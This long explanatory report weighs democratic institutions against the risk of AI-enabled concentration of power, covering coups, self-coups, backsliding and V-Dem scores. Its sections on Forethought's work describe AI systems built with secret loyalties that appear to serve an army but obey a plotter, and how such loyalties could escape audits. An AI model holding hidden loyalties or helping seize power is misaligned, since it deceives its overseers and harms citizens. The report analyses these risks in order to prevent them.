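# The strength of democratic institutions in leading AI nations and the risk of AI-enabled concentration of power

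## What is being estimated, and why democratic institutions matter to it

AI-enabled concentration of power is the use of advanced artificial intelligence by a small group to gain or keep power that no one else can check. The group might be a president and a few aides, a handful of generals, or the executives of an AI company. Estimating how likely this is requires assessing courts, legislatures, armies, civil services and elections. These institutions have a good record in long-established democracies. According to *Extreme power concentration*, a profile of the problem by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, mature democracies almost never suffer coups, and democracies rarely decline all the way into dictatorship. But that record comes from a time when people did all the work of governing and fighting, and AI may come to do much of it.

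The definition includes the words "that no one else can check", so a president with a large majority and a compliant party does not meet it while a court can still strike down a decree and the next election can still remove the government. 80,000 Hours uses the term more narrowly, for a situation in which a small number of people make all the important decisions about the future. Capturing a single government, even a very powerful one, would be only a step towards that. People who agree on the facts can therefore give different probabilities because they are estimating different outcomes.

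### Three routes inside one state

A coup is the illegal seizure of state power by soldiers or other insiders, by force or the threat of force. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, compiled a list of coups and coup attempts that they still update. It includes only cases in which members of the military or the state elite illegally and openly try to unseat the sitting executive, and an attempt counts as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. Using another dataset, Colpus, Timoneda reports that about half of all attempts since 1946 failed to unseat the incumbent, and that nearly three-quarters of attempts take place in dictatorships. Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, found that the chance of a democratic government falling to a coup dropped almost to zero in the early 2000s and then rose slightly.

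In a self-coup, also called an executive coup, a leader who already holds office illegally seizes more power. Powell and Thyne's definition excludes these cases because the leader is the perpetrator rather than the target, so a base rate taken from their list alone will miss them. *Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith 2024) lists 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022, along with 90 other candidates that did not fully meet its criteria. It draws on eight earlier datasets, partly because scholars disagree about which cases count as self-coups.

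The best-known recent attempt took place in South Korea. On 3 December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in a late-night television address, and armed soldiers flew to the parliament by helicopter and tried to storm the chamber. Citizens and parliamentary staff barricaded the entrances, lawmakers forced their way in and voted unanimously against the decree, and Yoon backed down within six hours. *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol handed life sentence* (Regan, Seo and Bae, 2026) describes that night and reports that a Seoul court sentenced him in February 2026 to life in prison for leading an insurrection. His appeal was still pending in July.

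It is unclear whether self-coups are becoming rarer. Bermeo counted five in the 1990s and found that Niger was the only democracy to suffer one between 2000 and 2013. Chin and Wright, who helped create Colpus, wrote in Asia Times after the events in Seoul that self-coups were becoming more common. Bermeo's count stops in 2013 and covers only democracies, so both may be right.

Democratic backsliding, the slowest of the routes, is the gradual removal of checks on power by an elected government. Bermeo uses the term more broadly, for any weakening of democratic institutions by the state, including coups, and calls the gradual kind "executive aggrandizement". Her main example of the gradual kind is Turkey. In 2010 Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's government won a referendum on two dozen constitutional changes, one of which let the president name fourteen of the seventeen judges on the Constitutional Court.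 In 2014 parliament gave the justice minister power to appoint members of the council that oversees judges, and within six months more than three thousand sitting judges had lost their posts. Voters or elected officials approved each change. Such approval is typical of this route and makes resistance harder, because there may be no plainly illegal act for a soldier or a judge to point to.

Backsliding is also more likely than a successful coup to stop short of unchecked power. It often leaves a country with real elections but unfair competition, and Bermeo judged the newer forms easier to reverse than the older ones. Counting every case of backsliding as a concentration of power would therefore produce an estimate that is far too high.

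The three routes overlap. GIGA (2025), a German research institute for area studies, calls Yoon's declaration a self-coup and the culmination of years of backsliding, during which he had politicised the security services. Goldsmith likewise notes that self-coups overlap with slower takeovers by incumbents. *Incumbent takeovers* combines fast and slow power grabs by sitting leaders in a single dataset, which lists 495 of them by 279 leaders in 132 countries between 1918 and 2019. Estimating the three routes separately and adding the results would be a mistake, because the same leader may take two of them, and success on one changes the odds on the next.

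Power could also become concentrated by routes other than the three described here. A company might grow so rich that governments could no longer control it, or a few people might control so much of what everyone else reads and hears that opposition never forms. The three routes described here are those that courts, parliaments and armies exist to stop, or at least those where these institutions' past performance offers some evidence.

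### A probability with a period and a condition

An estimate of this risk is a probability, and it means little unless it specifies an outcome, a period and a condition. The number in this example is invented: "There is a 5 per cent chance that a small group will hold unchecked power in the United States within ten years after AI first outperforms the best human experts at strategy, weapons design and hacking." The outcome is a small group holding unchecked power in the United States, the period is ten years, and the condition is that AI has outperformed the best human experts in those three fields.

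The length of the period matters because small yearly risks accumulate. A steady risk of 1 per cent a year adds up to a little under 10 per cent over ten years and about 26 per cent over thirty. This risk is unlikely to stay steady as AI changes, which is another reason to define the period by a level of AI capability as well as by dates.

The condition separates a question about technology from a question about politics. In symbols, with A for "AI reaches the stated level within the period" and C for "power becomes concentrated":

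P(C) = P(A) × P(C given A) + P(not A) × P(C given not A)

Suppose that the last term is small enough to ignore. One forecaster gives the AI a 4 per cent chance of arriving and institutions a 50 per cent chance of failing if it does. Another puts those chances at 40 per cent and 5 per cent. Both arrive at an overall risk of 2 per cent. Only the conditional figures show that they disagree about both probabilities and would presumably want different things done.

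Expert estimates of P(A) also depend heavily on how the question is worded. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, and a 50 per cent chance that it could automate all human occupations only by 2116. The two descriptions sound almost alike, but the answers are 69 years apart. A conditional estimate leaves this disagreement unresolved, but it lets people who know about courts and armies say something useful despite it.

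Institutions mainly affect P(C given A). They can deter would-be usurpers, who expect to fail and go to prison, and they can defeat an attempt once it has begun. Past data show the second effect much more clearly than the first, because datasets don't record attempts that were never made.

### The countries that matter

An estimate of this kind has to specify a country, and the one that builds the most capable AI matters most. Its leaders and companies would be the first to have systems able to replace large numbers of people. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, argues that whoever seized such a country might go on to dominate the others. At present that country is the United States, home of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so its institutions need the closest study.

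China is the leading non-democracy in AI and the country most likely to take the lead overall. No independent court or competitive national election constrains its leaders today, so the useful question there is how far they still depend on party officials, soldiers and police, and what would happen if they no longer did.

Several democracies hold other parts of the supply chain. Britain and France have important laboratories. Taiwan manufactures most of the world's advanced chips, South Korea makes much of the memory that AI systems use, and the Netherlands builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Others have computing power, or "compute", in large data centres on their soil. A seizure of power in one of these countries would probably not give anyone control of the most advanced AI, but it could give unaccountable rulers control of a supply bottleneck. A government can also automate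 its police and ministries with AI systems bought from abroad.

### What makes institutions strong

Institutional strength is how reliably courts, legislatures, elections, the civil service and the armed forces hold leaders to the law. It has several parts, and South Korea's crisis gives a clear example of each.

The rule of law requires that laws bind those who govern as well as those they govern. In July 2026, South Korea's highest court upheld a seven-year prison sentence against former president Yoon in a separate case (Kim 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*). His offences included procedural violations, such as bypassing his Cabinet's right to deliberate before he declared martial law and falsifying the official proclamation to hide the omission.

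Judicial independence is the ability of judges to rule against a government without fear of losing their jobs. South Korea's Constitutional Court removed President Yoon from office in April 2025 after finding that his martial law decree had no legal basis. Legislative oversight is the ability of a parliament to examine the executive's actions and stop them, as the National Assembly did when it voted down martial law while soldiers were on its grounds.

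Civil-military norms are the shared expectations that soldiers obey elected civilians, stay out of politics and refuse clearly illegal orders. The evidence from Seoul on the strength of these norms is mixed. Troops went to the Assembly when their commanders sent them. Once there, they were reluctant to attack the crowd, according to a commentary that ArcaMax republished.

An impartial civil service applies the same rules to everyone, whichever party is in power. Election commission staff, for example, must count the opposition's votes as carefully as the government's. Yoon's forces occupied South Korea's election commission, and Dong-Ilbo's *Former President Yoon gets life for insurrection* (2026) reports that the trial court listed this occupation among the acts that made up the insurrection. Free elections let voters replace a government that has lost their trust. After Yoon's removal,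 his rival Lee Jae Myung won the early presidential election.

All six parts more or less worked, and Yoon failed, but it is less clear how much credit the institutions deserve. GIGA's analysts see the episode as a warning that partisan networks in the security services can undermine even well-institutionalised democracies. The commentary on ArcaMax notes that Yoon was unpopular and faced a robust opposition, and that a later plotter might have neither problem. Researchers try to look beyond single cases by scoring every country each year. The most prominent such score is V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1 and describes how institutions behave when people staff them.

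### Ten thousand people or none

A leader who illegally orders the legislature closed and the opposition arrested might need ten thousand people to carry out the order. Pilots have to fly, police have to make arrests, officers have to pass instructions down, and clerks have to draw up lists, stop salaries and cut telephone lines. Any of them can refuse, work slowly, call a journalist or warn the people on the list. Knowing this, the leader may never give the order. If AI systems that obeyed the leader could do all of this work, he would not need anyone else's cooperation.

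Both countries may have the same constitution, the same judges and the same score on every index. A court ruling against the first leader gives ten thousand people a reason to stop, and some protection if they do, while the second leader has no one in the chain of command who would notice the ruling. Some checks might still survive if defying them would leave the leader worse off than obeying. But a good part of the apparent strength of a court or parliament may be other people's willingness to act on its decisions. The central question is how much of that strength would remain once AI can do the work of the soldiers and officials who could refuse.

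The second leader does not yet exist. Armies, ministries and most other large undertakings still need people. 80,000 Hours notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Before AI could fully replace soldiers and officials, it would have to become capable of their work, which Forethought judged in April 2025 to be far beyond the systems of that time. Governments would then have to put it into their armies and offices. Progress in AI capabilities, however fast, does not by itself bring about that adoption.

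Partial automation may arrive much sooner. Coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other units did not intervene, so an army could keep most of its soldiers and still have enough automated force for its commander to act without their consent. Similarly, an administration could keep its staff but no longer need them to find, watch or prosecute the government's opponents. An order that once took ten thousand people to carry out might then take five hundred, few enough for a leader to choose them for their loyalty.

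## How published assessments use the strength of institutions

The Forethought report, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that an AI-enabled coup could happen even in an established democracy. In its account, military coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A general who wants to take over must therefore recruit people who don't want to help and who doubt that anyone else will. Replacing soldiers with obedient machines would remove this protection, however well it had worked before.

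The argument depends on that explanation, but mature democracies may avoid coups partly for other reasons. For example, a usurper might be unable to run a rich and complicated country against the will of its people. Automating the army would then remove only part of the protection. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, Davidson answers that sufficiently powerful AI could replace those uncooperative people too. But that would require automating far more than an army, so it would presumably happen later.

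### Which risk factors bypass institutions

The report names three risk factors. Singular loyalty means AI systems doing the work of soldiers or officials openly obey one leader. Secret loyalty means they appear to serve the army or ministry that uses them but work for someone else, most likely an executive at the company that built them. Exclusive access means a few people have AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design.

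A leader who wants AI systems loyal only to them usually has to get those systems past existing institutions. In one of the report's hypothetical scenarios, a popular president announces that AI systems throughout the executive branch will put his directives first. The press protests, officials resign, and the courts, under pressure from him, let the plan go ahead. Each of these groups had a much better chance of stopping him before the systems were in place than it would have afterwards.

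An AI system's secret loyalty bypasses these institutions because courts can't rule on a loyalty that nobody has found, and legislatures can't hold hearings about it. Testing systems before buying them is one of the main defences, but Forethought fears that if one company were far ahead, only that company would have the expertise to test its systems.

Democratic institutions can resist some uses of exclusive access to advanced AI better than others. A president might use it to outmanoeuvre parliament and the courts, which could still fight back with weaker tools. A company might use it to design and build weapons in secret, and face no opposition until the weapons were ready. Strong courts and an assertive legislature therefore offer most protection against an elected leader who wants obedient AI systems, and very little against a company that has built secret loyalties into them.

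### Trying, succeeding and holding on

Institutions can deter attempts to seize power, defeat them, and help to reverse a seizure that has succeeded, so an estimate of the risk can include institutions at three points.

Forethought suggests that many potential usurpers may be opportunists who would act only if it were easy, so even safeguards that a determined leader could remove might deter most attempts. It mostly means new safeguards, such as rules about what AI systems may do and audits for hidden loyalties. Davidson told AXRP that the risk of getting caught would deter a company more than a president. A company would have to hide for years what it had done, and someone with a better test might still discover it, whereas a president could openly demand obedient military systems and claim a right to them as commander-in-chief.

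Most of the report's argument concerns a coup's chance of success. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that a military coup succeeds when soldiers come to believe that it already has. Soldiers want to avoid a bloodbath and to finish on the winning side, so they watch what the others do. Davidson thinks a tenth of an automated army, secretly loyal to a plotter, would be enough for a coup if the other 90 per cent did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

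Hadshar's 80,000 Hours profile mentions two coups by very small human forces. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. Neither country was a long-established democracy, so these cases are poor evidence that the rest of the American army would stand aside if a small force attempted a coup.

Davidson also sees ways a company's attempt could fail. An automated army would probably contain hundreds of different AI systems running different equipment. Contractors might review the designs, and military security staff already worry about Chinese interference. He thinks it could be very hard to get a hidden loyalty into so many systems without being detected.

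Hadshar is less reassured by military caution. In an 80,000 Hours interview after she wrote the profile, Zershaaneh Qureshi pointed out that armies usually adopt technology slowly. Hadshar replied that this worried her more, because an army with little practice in vetting AI might have to deploy it in a hurry. She also said that the danger from a head of state depends heavily on how strong a country's institutions are and whether they are already compromised. This is the most direct statement by any of these authors that risk estimates for different countries should reflect the strength of their institutions. Davidson makes a similar judgement about China and Russia, where he sees a very large risk of an executive coup because their leaders have already completed at least half of the process.

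The 80,000 Hours profile gives more weight to reversal. One of its main reasons for ranking the problem so high is that it expects a concentration of power to be hard to reverse. If machines do all the economic and military work, strikes and uprisings lose their effect, because people have no labour to withhold and no force that could match the government's. A dictator's death might change nothing if AI systems went on pursuing his aims. Davidson describes a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular that it handed power back to a more democratic one. The military government needed the rest of society to make the country work, but a government with capable enough AI might not.

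In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar was more cautious about how long such a regime would last. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, and the Soviet Union lost a competition with rivals that its people could see. A regime that dominated the whole world would face neither pressure. But she doubts claims that anything will last forever, and thinks even ten years of such rule would be worth preventing.

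### A sudden seizure or a slow erosion

Davidson reads the historical record as showing that mature democracies withstand military coups well but executive coups much less well. One of his examples is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades but which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. He told AXRP that AI makes executive coups more plausible for two reasons. A leader with much better AI than his opponents would have an advantage in the long political struggle these coups involve. Such a leader would also need fewer supporters, and so would depend less on an ideology to hold them together.

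According to Forethought, a gradual weakening of institutions could lead to a sudden seizure of power, because a head of state who has already used AI to weaken the checks on his power will find it easier to insist that military systems obey him. So even if a military coup is unlikely in a healthy democracy, the risk depends on how healthy the democracy will be when military AI systems are deployed.

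Hadshar has focused less on coups since she co-wrote the report. She first drafted the 80,000 Hours profile about AI-enabled coups, then broadened it to extreme power concentration. In the 80,000 Hours interview, she said she did this partly because the original subject seemed more likely to provoke political fights, and partly because she had come to care more about other ways of concentrating power. She and Davidson disagree about how central seizures of power are, although he also takes wealth and control of information seriously. She expects many seizures would come at the end of a long, messy process, by which time plans to protect today's government might be irrelevant.

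In Hadshar's picture of such a future, the United States still holds elections and nobody defies a court. Small groups inside the parties choose the candidates with the help of biased AI from large technology companies, and the candidates compete to offer the most generous state benefits. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. Hadshar doesn't claim to know that this is more likely than a coup, and she says that great uncertainty is appropriate.

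*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes how democratic institutions could erode without anyone plotting against them. Carvalho, an Oxford economist, argues that owners of capital have always depended on other people's labour and skills, and that a country's military power has depended on its population. Capable AI and humanoid robots would end that dependence. Elites would then have a reason to undo reforms such as public education, and no incentive to support a basic income for displaced workers. Democratic institutions rest on mutual dependence between classes, as well as on empathy and national identity, and he expects them to break in this scenario.

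If Carvalho is right, AI weakens democratic institutions even when nobody is trying to seize power. Assessments then can't treat institutional strength as fixed, and a forecast that starts with the probability of an attempted takeover will miss this danger. However, his mechanism requires much more automation than a coup does, because elites must be able to do without most of the workforce.

### The case that existing checks are enough

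The 80,000 Hours profile lists five objections to working on AI-enabled concentration of power. Concentrated power might reduce other dangers, such as a war between great powers. Life under it might still be comfortable. Efforts to prevent it might backfire or be hopeless. Finally, power might stay widely distributed by default, and this is the only objection of the five that would make concentration unlikely.

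Part of that objection is that ordinary regulation and the existing institutions of a country like the United States might be enough to share out the gains from automation and prevent the misuse of large AI workforces. Voters, journalists and civil society have power now and will fight to keep it, provided they can tell what is happening. Other parts have little to do with institutions. AI may never become powerful enough, or automating AI research may speed it up too little for one company to pull far ahead. Would-be usurpers may also fear that the AI would turn on them. Hadshar believed the risk was serious when writing this version of the objection, and a committed sceptic might well make a stronger case.

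In the 80,000 Hours interview, Qureshi observed that almost nobody wants power to become so concentrated. Hadshar gave two main reasons why the majority might still lose. Events might move too fast for institutions to respond, or people might not understand what was happening because of the pace, unequal access to good AI, or deliberate deception. Today's checks on power developed over centuries to work at human speed, and she doubts they would automatically keep up with vast AI workforces.

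Much of the disagreement is therefore about the pace of change. Hadshar said that if change continued at its usual speed, she would expect human institutions to respond in time, but she doesn't find that pace plausible. She also finds some reason for optimism in Norway, whose democracy survived large oil revenues, and in the possibility that manual workers will gain bargaining power before they lose it, which would leave time to strengthen institutions. Slower progress would not remove every danger, because a president could make military AI personally loyal to him even if several equally capable companies were selling it.

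A stronger check can also shift risk from one actor to another instead of reducing it. Closer government supervision of AI companies would make it harder for a company to seize power but could make it easier for a government. In Hadshar's example, a well-meaning company might secretly build in a way to disable its systems if a government misused them to seize power, and audits for hidden loyalties would remove that protection along with the loyalties.

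### The probabilities they give

Most of these assessments describe the risk in words rather than numbers. Forethought concludes that it is "alarmingly high" but says that countermeasures could reduce it to very low levels. The 80,000 Hours profile calls the probability high enough to be very concerning but far from a certainty. Carvalho introduces his scenario as a "tail risk", an unlikely but extreme outcome.

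The profile cites probabilities for developments that could contribute to the risk. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 30 per cent chance that a G20 country would field a fully autonomous lethal AI weapon system by 2030. In the survey of AI researchers that the profile uses for its timelines, the typical respondent gave a 20 per cent chance of explosive progress two years after machines reached human level. Neither figure is an estimate of how likely power is to become concentrated.

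When Filan asked how likely an AI-enabled coup was in the United States, Davidson said 10 per cent, called the number "very made up", and added that his probability of AI itself taking over was about the same. He did not specify a period or a level of AI capability. He reasons that a very small number of companies will likely develop superintelligent AI, so the 10 per cent seems to include the chance that the technology arrives at all.

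Davidson reached his estimate by assuming two uncertain steps, each with a probability of about 40 per cent. The first was that a company executive would decide to do something as extreme as building in a secret loyalty before the world had put checks in place to prevent it. The second was that the plan would work. Multiplying the two gives 16 per cent, and Davidson told AXRP that the total should perhaps be higher, because a president might also seize power. Courts and Congress hardly figure in this calculation. He sees few effective checks on the heads of AI companies today, and the checks that might stop them do not yet exist. The 10 per cent also covers only whether a coup takes place, not whether anyone could later undo it.

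## How the strength of democratic institutions is measured

One way to measure the strength of courts and legislatures is the Liberal Democracy Index from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden that scores 179 countries every year.

### From experts' answers to a score

Some of the index is factual, such as the share of adults allowed to vote, but most of it is expert judgement. Experts on each country answer set questions about how its institutions work in practice, usually on a scale from 0 to 4. According to *V-Dem Methodology v16* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026), about 85 per cent of these experts are academics. About two-thirds are citizens or residents of the country they assess.

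Two experts who agree about a parliament may still rate it differently because one is stricter. To detect this, V-Dem also has experts rate short descriptions of invented countries, and some experts rate several real countries. A statistical model uses the overlapping ratings to estimate how strict and reliable each expert is, and adjusts the ratings accordingly. It produces a best estimate and an uncertainty range for each item, and V-Dem carries that uncertainty through to the final score.

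V-Dem then combines the items into an electoral and a liberal component. The electoral component has five parts, each scored from 0 to 1:

- elected officials (O): whether those who govern owe their positions to elections
- suffrage (S): the share of the population with the right to vote
- clean elections (C): the independence of election authorities, the accuracy of the voter register, and the absence of fraud, vote buying and intimidation
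- freedom of association (A): whether parties and civil society groups can form and operate without repression
- freedom of expression (X): censorship, harassment of journalists, media bias, and the freedom of academics and ordinary people to speak

The formula takes the average of a product and a weighted sum:

E = ½ × (O × S × C × A × X) + ½ × (O/8 + S/8 + C/4 + A/4 + X/4)

Including the product means that a serious failure in one part greatly lowers the overall score. A country with completely fraudulent elections and perfect marks for everything else would get 0.75 from the weighted sum alone, but it gets only 0.375 overall because its product is zero.

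The liberal component judges a democracy by the limits placed on its government, especially the executive. The QoG Institute's *Liberal component index*, a data page that reproduces V-Dem's definition, calls this a "negative" view of political power. The component is a simple average of three indices. The judicial constraints index covers whether judges are independent and whether the government obeys them and respects the constitution. The legislative constraints index covers whether anyone questions and investigates the executive, and whether opposition parties in the legislature can do their job. The third index, equality before the law and individual liberty, includes access to justice, freedom from torture and political killings, and an impartial public administration.

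With L for the liberal component, the full index is:

LDI = 0.25 × E^1.585 + 0.25 × L + 0.5 × E^1.585 × L

The exponent gives a country with an electoral score of 0.5 and a perfect liberal score an overall score of 0.5. V-Dem considers checks on a government less important where elections are poor.

### The American scores for 2025

The United States scored 0.79 in 2023, 0.75 in 2024 and 0.57 in 2025, and it fell from 20th place to 51st in 2025 alone. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) calls this the largest one-year drop in an American series that goes back to 1789. Hungary took more than four years to fall by a similar amount. The 2025 drop returned the United States to its 1965 level, but the faults of the civil rights era mainly concerned who could vote and who had equal rights, whereas Nord and colleagues now point to executive overreach and the intimidation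 of the media and other critics.

| Part of the index | Earlier score | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative constraints | 0.86 (2024) | 0.61 |
| Judicial constraints | 0.90 (2024) | 0.84 |
| Equality before the law and individual liberty | 0.94 (2023) | 0.82 |
| Freedom of expression | 0.94 (2023) | 0.73 |
| Freedom of association | 0.94 (2024) | 0.91 |

Legislative constraints fell by 29 per cent, which Nord and colleagues round up to a third. Much of the fall comes from two items, both scored from 0 to 4. "Executive oversight" fell from 3.2 in 2023 to 1.4 in 2025, and "legislature investigates in practice" fell from 3.7 to 2.3. Nord and colleagues take this to mean that Congress is now unlikely to investigate illegal or unethical conduct by the executive. They also note that President Trump signed 225 executive orders in 2025, while Congress passed 49 laws, almost all on minor matters.

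Part of this decline may reflect which party controls Congress more than lasting damage to the institution. Republicans held both chambers throughout 2025 and had little wish to investigate a Republican president. If so, the score could recover quickly under an opposition majority, but a check that depends on who won the last election may be absent when it is needed.

The courts did better, though their score was still the lowest since 1900. Experts gave lower marks for the Supreme Court's independence and for the administration's compliance with the Supreme Court and the courts in general.

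These figures also show how much averaging can hide. The three liberal scores for 2025 average about 0.76, so the overall index of 0.57 implies an electoral component of about 0.73. If Congress stopped constraining the president altogether, so that its score fell from 0.61 to zero, and nothing else changed, the overall index would fall only to about 0.46. The scores for courts and civil liberties would partly offset the zero for Congress, but in practice a president unchecked by Congress might soon turn against the courts.

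The index could fall only a little further in 2025 because most of its election items could not change. Experts score these items as of election day, and the scores carry over in years without a national election. The 2025 scores for these items are therefore based on the 2024 elections, which V-Dem's experts considered free and fair. In 2025 the president signed an order requiring proof of citizenship for voter registration, but courts blocked much of it. The Justice Department requested voter lists from nearly every state and sued the 24 that refused. The clean elections score could not reflect any harm these actions did to elections until experts had assessed the November 2026 midterms. Freedom of expression is also part of the electoral component, but its score could fall in 2025 because experts assess it continuously.

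The 0.57 score therefore combines a 2025 judgement of Congress, the courts and the press with a 2024 judgement of elections. V-Dem also recalculates the scores for every past year when it issues new data, so the score for a given year may differ between editions.

### Other measures of the same country

Freedom House, an American organisation that has long rated political rights and civil liberties around the world, publishes the *US Democracy Tracker* (2026). Its first issue covers 1 July to 16 October 2026 and sorts developments into eight categories. It rates one category as stable, five, including elections, as "under pressure", and two, government accountability and freedom of the media, as "serious concern", its worst rating. Because the tracker is quarterly and covers elections continuously, it can register a threat to a coming vote that V-Dem's election items would miss. However,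 its three broad labels are harder to use in a calculation than a score.

Freedom House also gives every country a yearly score out of 100, based on the views of local experts. Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America’s democracy* (2026) presents this score alongside indexes from V-Dem and the Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU). The EIU rates elections, governance, civil liberties, participation and political culture out of 10.

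| Year | V-Dem | Freedom House | EIU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.85 | 90 | 8.05 |
| 2020 | 0.73 | 83 | 7.92 |
| 2023 | 0.79 | 83 | 7.85 |
| 2024 | 0.75 | 84 | 7.85 |
| 2025 | 0.57 | 81 | 7.65 |

The V-Dem, Freedom House and EIU scores for the United States all fell in 2025, and all are well below their levels of ten years earlier. V-Dem's score fell by 24 per cent in 2025, Freedom House's by less than 4 per cent and the EIU's by less than 3. These percentages are only roughly comparable because the scales are built so differently, but the gap is too large to ignore. The earlier trends also differ. Between 2020 and 2023 V-Dem's score partly recovered, while Freedom House's did not change and the EIU's slipped. A forecaster who relied on V-Dem would therefore conclude that American institutions had weakened a great deal since 2023, rather than slightly, as Freedom House's score suggests.

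*The Global State of Democracy 2026*, by International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation in Stockholm, covers 174 countries with data going back to 1975. Passages quoted by Talking Points Memo list seven statistically significant declines in the United States between 2020 and 2025: access to justice, judicial independence, effective parliament, free political parties, freedom of expression, freedom of the press and economic equality. All except free political parties are at their lowest since the data began. In WYSO's *State of U.S. democracy reaches new low, report finds*, a radio report from NPR, Seema Shah, who heads IDEA's assessment team, describes declines in nearly half of IDEA's 30 indicators, presumably including some too small to be statistically significant.

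IDEA agrees with V-Dem that Congress has become much weaker. But IDEA compares 2025 with 2020, which was already a poor year for the United States on V-Dem's index, so the two organisations are not measuring quite the same decline. IDEA's assessment is also not fully independent of V-Dem's. It uses V-Dem data, and International IDEA's *The Global State of Democracy Indices Codebook* (2026) acknowledges several V-Dem scholars as early advisers and credits a V-Dem project manager with helping to develop the method.

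Bright Line Watch, a group of American political scientists, asks hundreds of colleagues at US universities to rate the country's democracy from 0 to 100. The average rating fell from 67 after the November 2024 election to 55 in February 2025, weeks into Trump's second term. Because the survey is repeated several times a year, it detects change much sooner than a yearly index, but it may also be more sensitive to respondents' passing moods.

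The World Justice Project measures the rule of law rather than democracy as a whole. It covers limits on government power, corruption, public order, and how well civil and criminal courts work for ordinary people. It surveys households as well as lawyers and other experts, so it relies less on academic opinion than the other indexes do. It ranked the United States 26th of 142 countries in 2024, close to V-Dem's 20th place for the same year. A country can keep a respectable rank on such an index even if its legislature stops checking the president, because much of the score depends on things like crime and the cost of going to court.

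### Can experts be trusted to see a decline?

Little and Meng (2024), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, raised a doubt that applies to nearly all of these measures. Years of articles about the death of democracy might lead experts to rate countries more harshly even if nothing had changed. Little and Meng therefore used indicators that require little judgement to record, such as whether governing parties lose elections, how large their victories are, whether leaders escape term limits, and how many journalists are in prison or have been killed. They found little sign of global backsliding on these indicators over the previous decade, but accepted that it might be happening in ways that only judgement can detect.

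V-Dem researchers responded in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (Knutsen and colleagues, 2024), arguing that such indicators capture only part of democracy and miss the subtler methods that elected leaders now use to weaken it. For example, a government that controls the courts and broadcasters may not need to jail journalists or cancel elections. The researchers also found little evidence that V-Dem's experts had become more pessimistic over time.

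The two sides disagree less than the headlines suggest. V-Dem's most striking global finding, that democracy is back to its 1978 level, weights countries by population, so India counts for far more than Denmark. If every country counts equally, the world average is 10 per cent below its 2012 peak, according to Nord and colleagues. A change in experts' mood could more easily produce a fall of that size than one as large as the fall recorded for the United States.

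The United States is a harder test of expert judgement. V-Dem's statistical model can correct for one expert who is always stricter than another, but if most of a country's experts become more pessimistic together, it will be hard for the model to separate that shift from a real decline. Most of V-Dem's experts are academics, and in 2025 the Trump administration used federal funding to pressure universities, which may have affected their view of the administration. Coppedge and colleagues refer readers to a study by Tetteh and Edgell of whether experts' errors change over time, so V-Dem takes the problem seriously.

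If the experts had simply become more pessimistic about the United States, its scores should all have fallen by similar amounts. Instead, legislative constraints fell by 0.25, judicial constraints by 0.06 and freedom of association by 0.03, so the experts seem to have distinguished between these areas. They may still have exaggerated the decline in the areas that alarmed them most, and the much smaller drop in Freedom House's score is a reason to keep that possibility open.

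Little and Meng's indicators would not settle the question for 2025 either. Their approach treats the last presidential election, in which the governing party lost and left office, as a sign of health. For now, anyone who distrusts the experts can only count laws, orders and lawsuits, and interpreting those counts still requires judgment.

I would treat the direction of the American decline as well established and its size as uncertain.

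### What the scores leave out

V-Dem Institute's *Structure of V-Dem Indices, Components, and Indicators* (2026) lists every item in the Liberal Democracy Index, and none measures whether soldiers or officials would refuse an unlawful order. The closest item, "rigorous and impartial public administration", covers how far officials obey the law and treat like cases alike. Officials can do both for years without receiving an order they ought to refuse. V-Dem publishes a separate military index, which covers whether the armed forces can appoint or remove a country's leader. An army that never interferes in politics does well on that index, but the habit of obedience that keeps it out of politics could also make it more willing to carry out a president's illegal order.

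The index has no item on automation, so a country could replace soldiers and clerks with AI systems without changing its score. The score would fall only once the president stopped obeying the courts or tolerating the opposition, which would be too late for it to serve as a warning.

The index also leaves out the power of private companies, so it is little help in judging whether a company could build secret loyalties into military systems. It does not include regional or local governments either, which V-Dem measures in a different index. That is a serious gap for the United States, where the states run elections and Nord and colleagues see state governments and state courts as a possible check on the federal government.

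Even the items that measure checks on the executive show only whether those checks work, not why. The United States would have the same score of 0.84 for judicial constraints whether presidents obeyed judges because their own officials would refuse to help them defy a ruling or because defiance would lose them votes and money.

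## How well past scores have predicted which democracies survive

Democracies with high scores have broken down less often than those with low scores, and rich, old democracies have hardly ever broken down. But most democracies whose scores had begun a serious fall went on to break down. The United States is now both a rich, old democracy and one whose scores have begun a serious fall, so a forecast based on only one of these patterns could be badly wrong.

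### Income and age

In *What Makes Democracies Endure?* (1996), Adam Przeworski and his co-authors followed 135 countries between 1950 and 1990. They counted a country as a democracy if the opposition had some chance of winning an election and taking office. Their data included 101 democracies and 40 transitions to dictatorship. Affluence, steady growth and a parliamentary system were among the conditions that made a democracy likely to last another year. Dictatorships did not become more likely to turn democratic as they developed, so the link between wealth and democracy seems to come mainly from rich democracies surviving. Przeworski and Limongi later suggested in *Modernization* that democracies become resilient once they pass a certain income.

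Milan Svolik's *Which Democracies Will Last?* (2014) looked for an age after which a democracy's risk of breakdown drops sharply and stays low. It found that the odds of survival improve greatly after about 20 years. Svolik also studied military coups and takeovers by elected leaders separately, and found that new democracies become safer from coups as they age, but not from takeovers.

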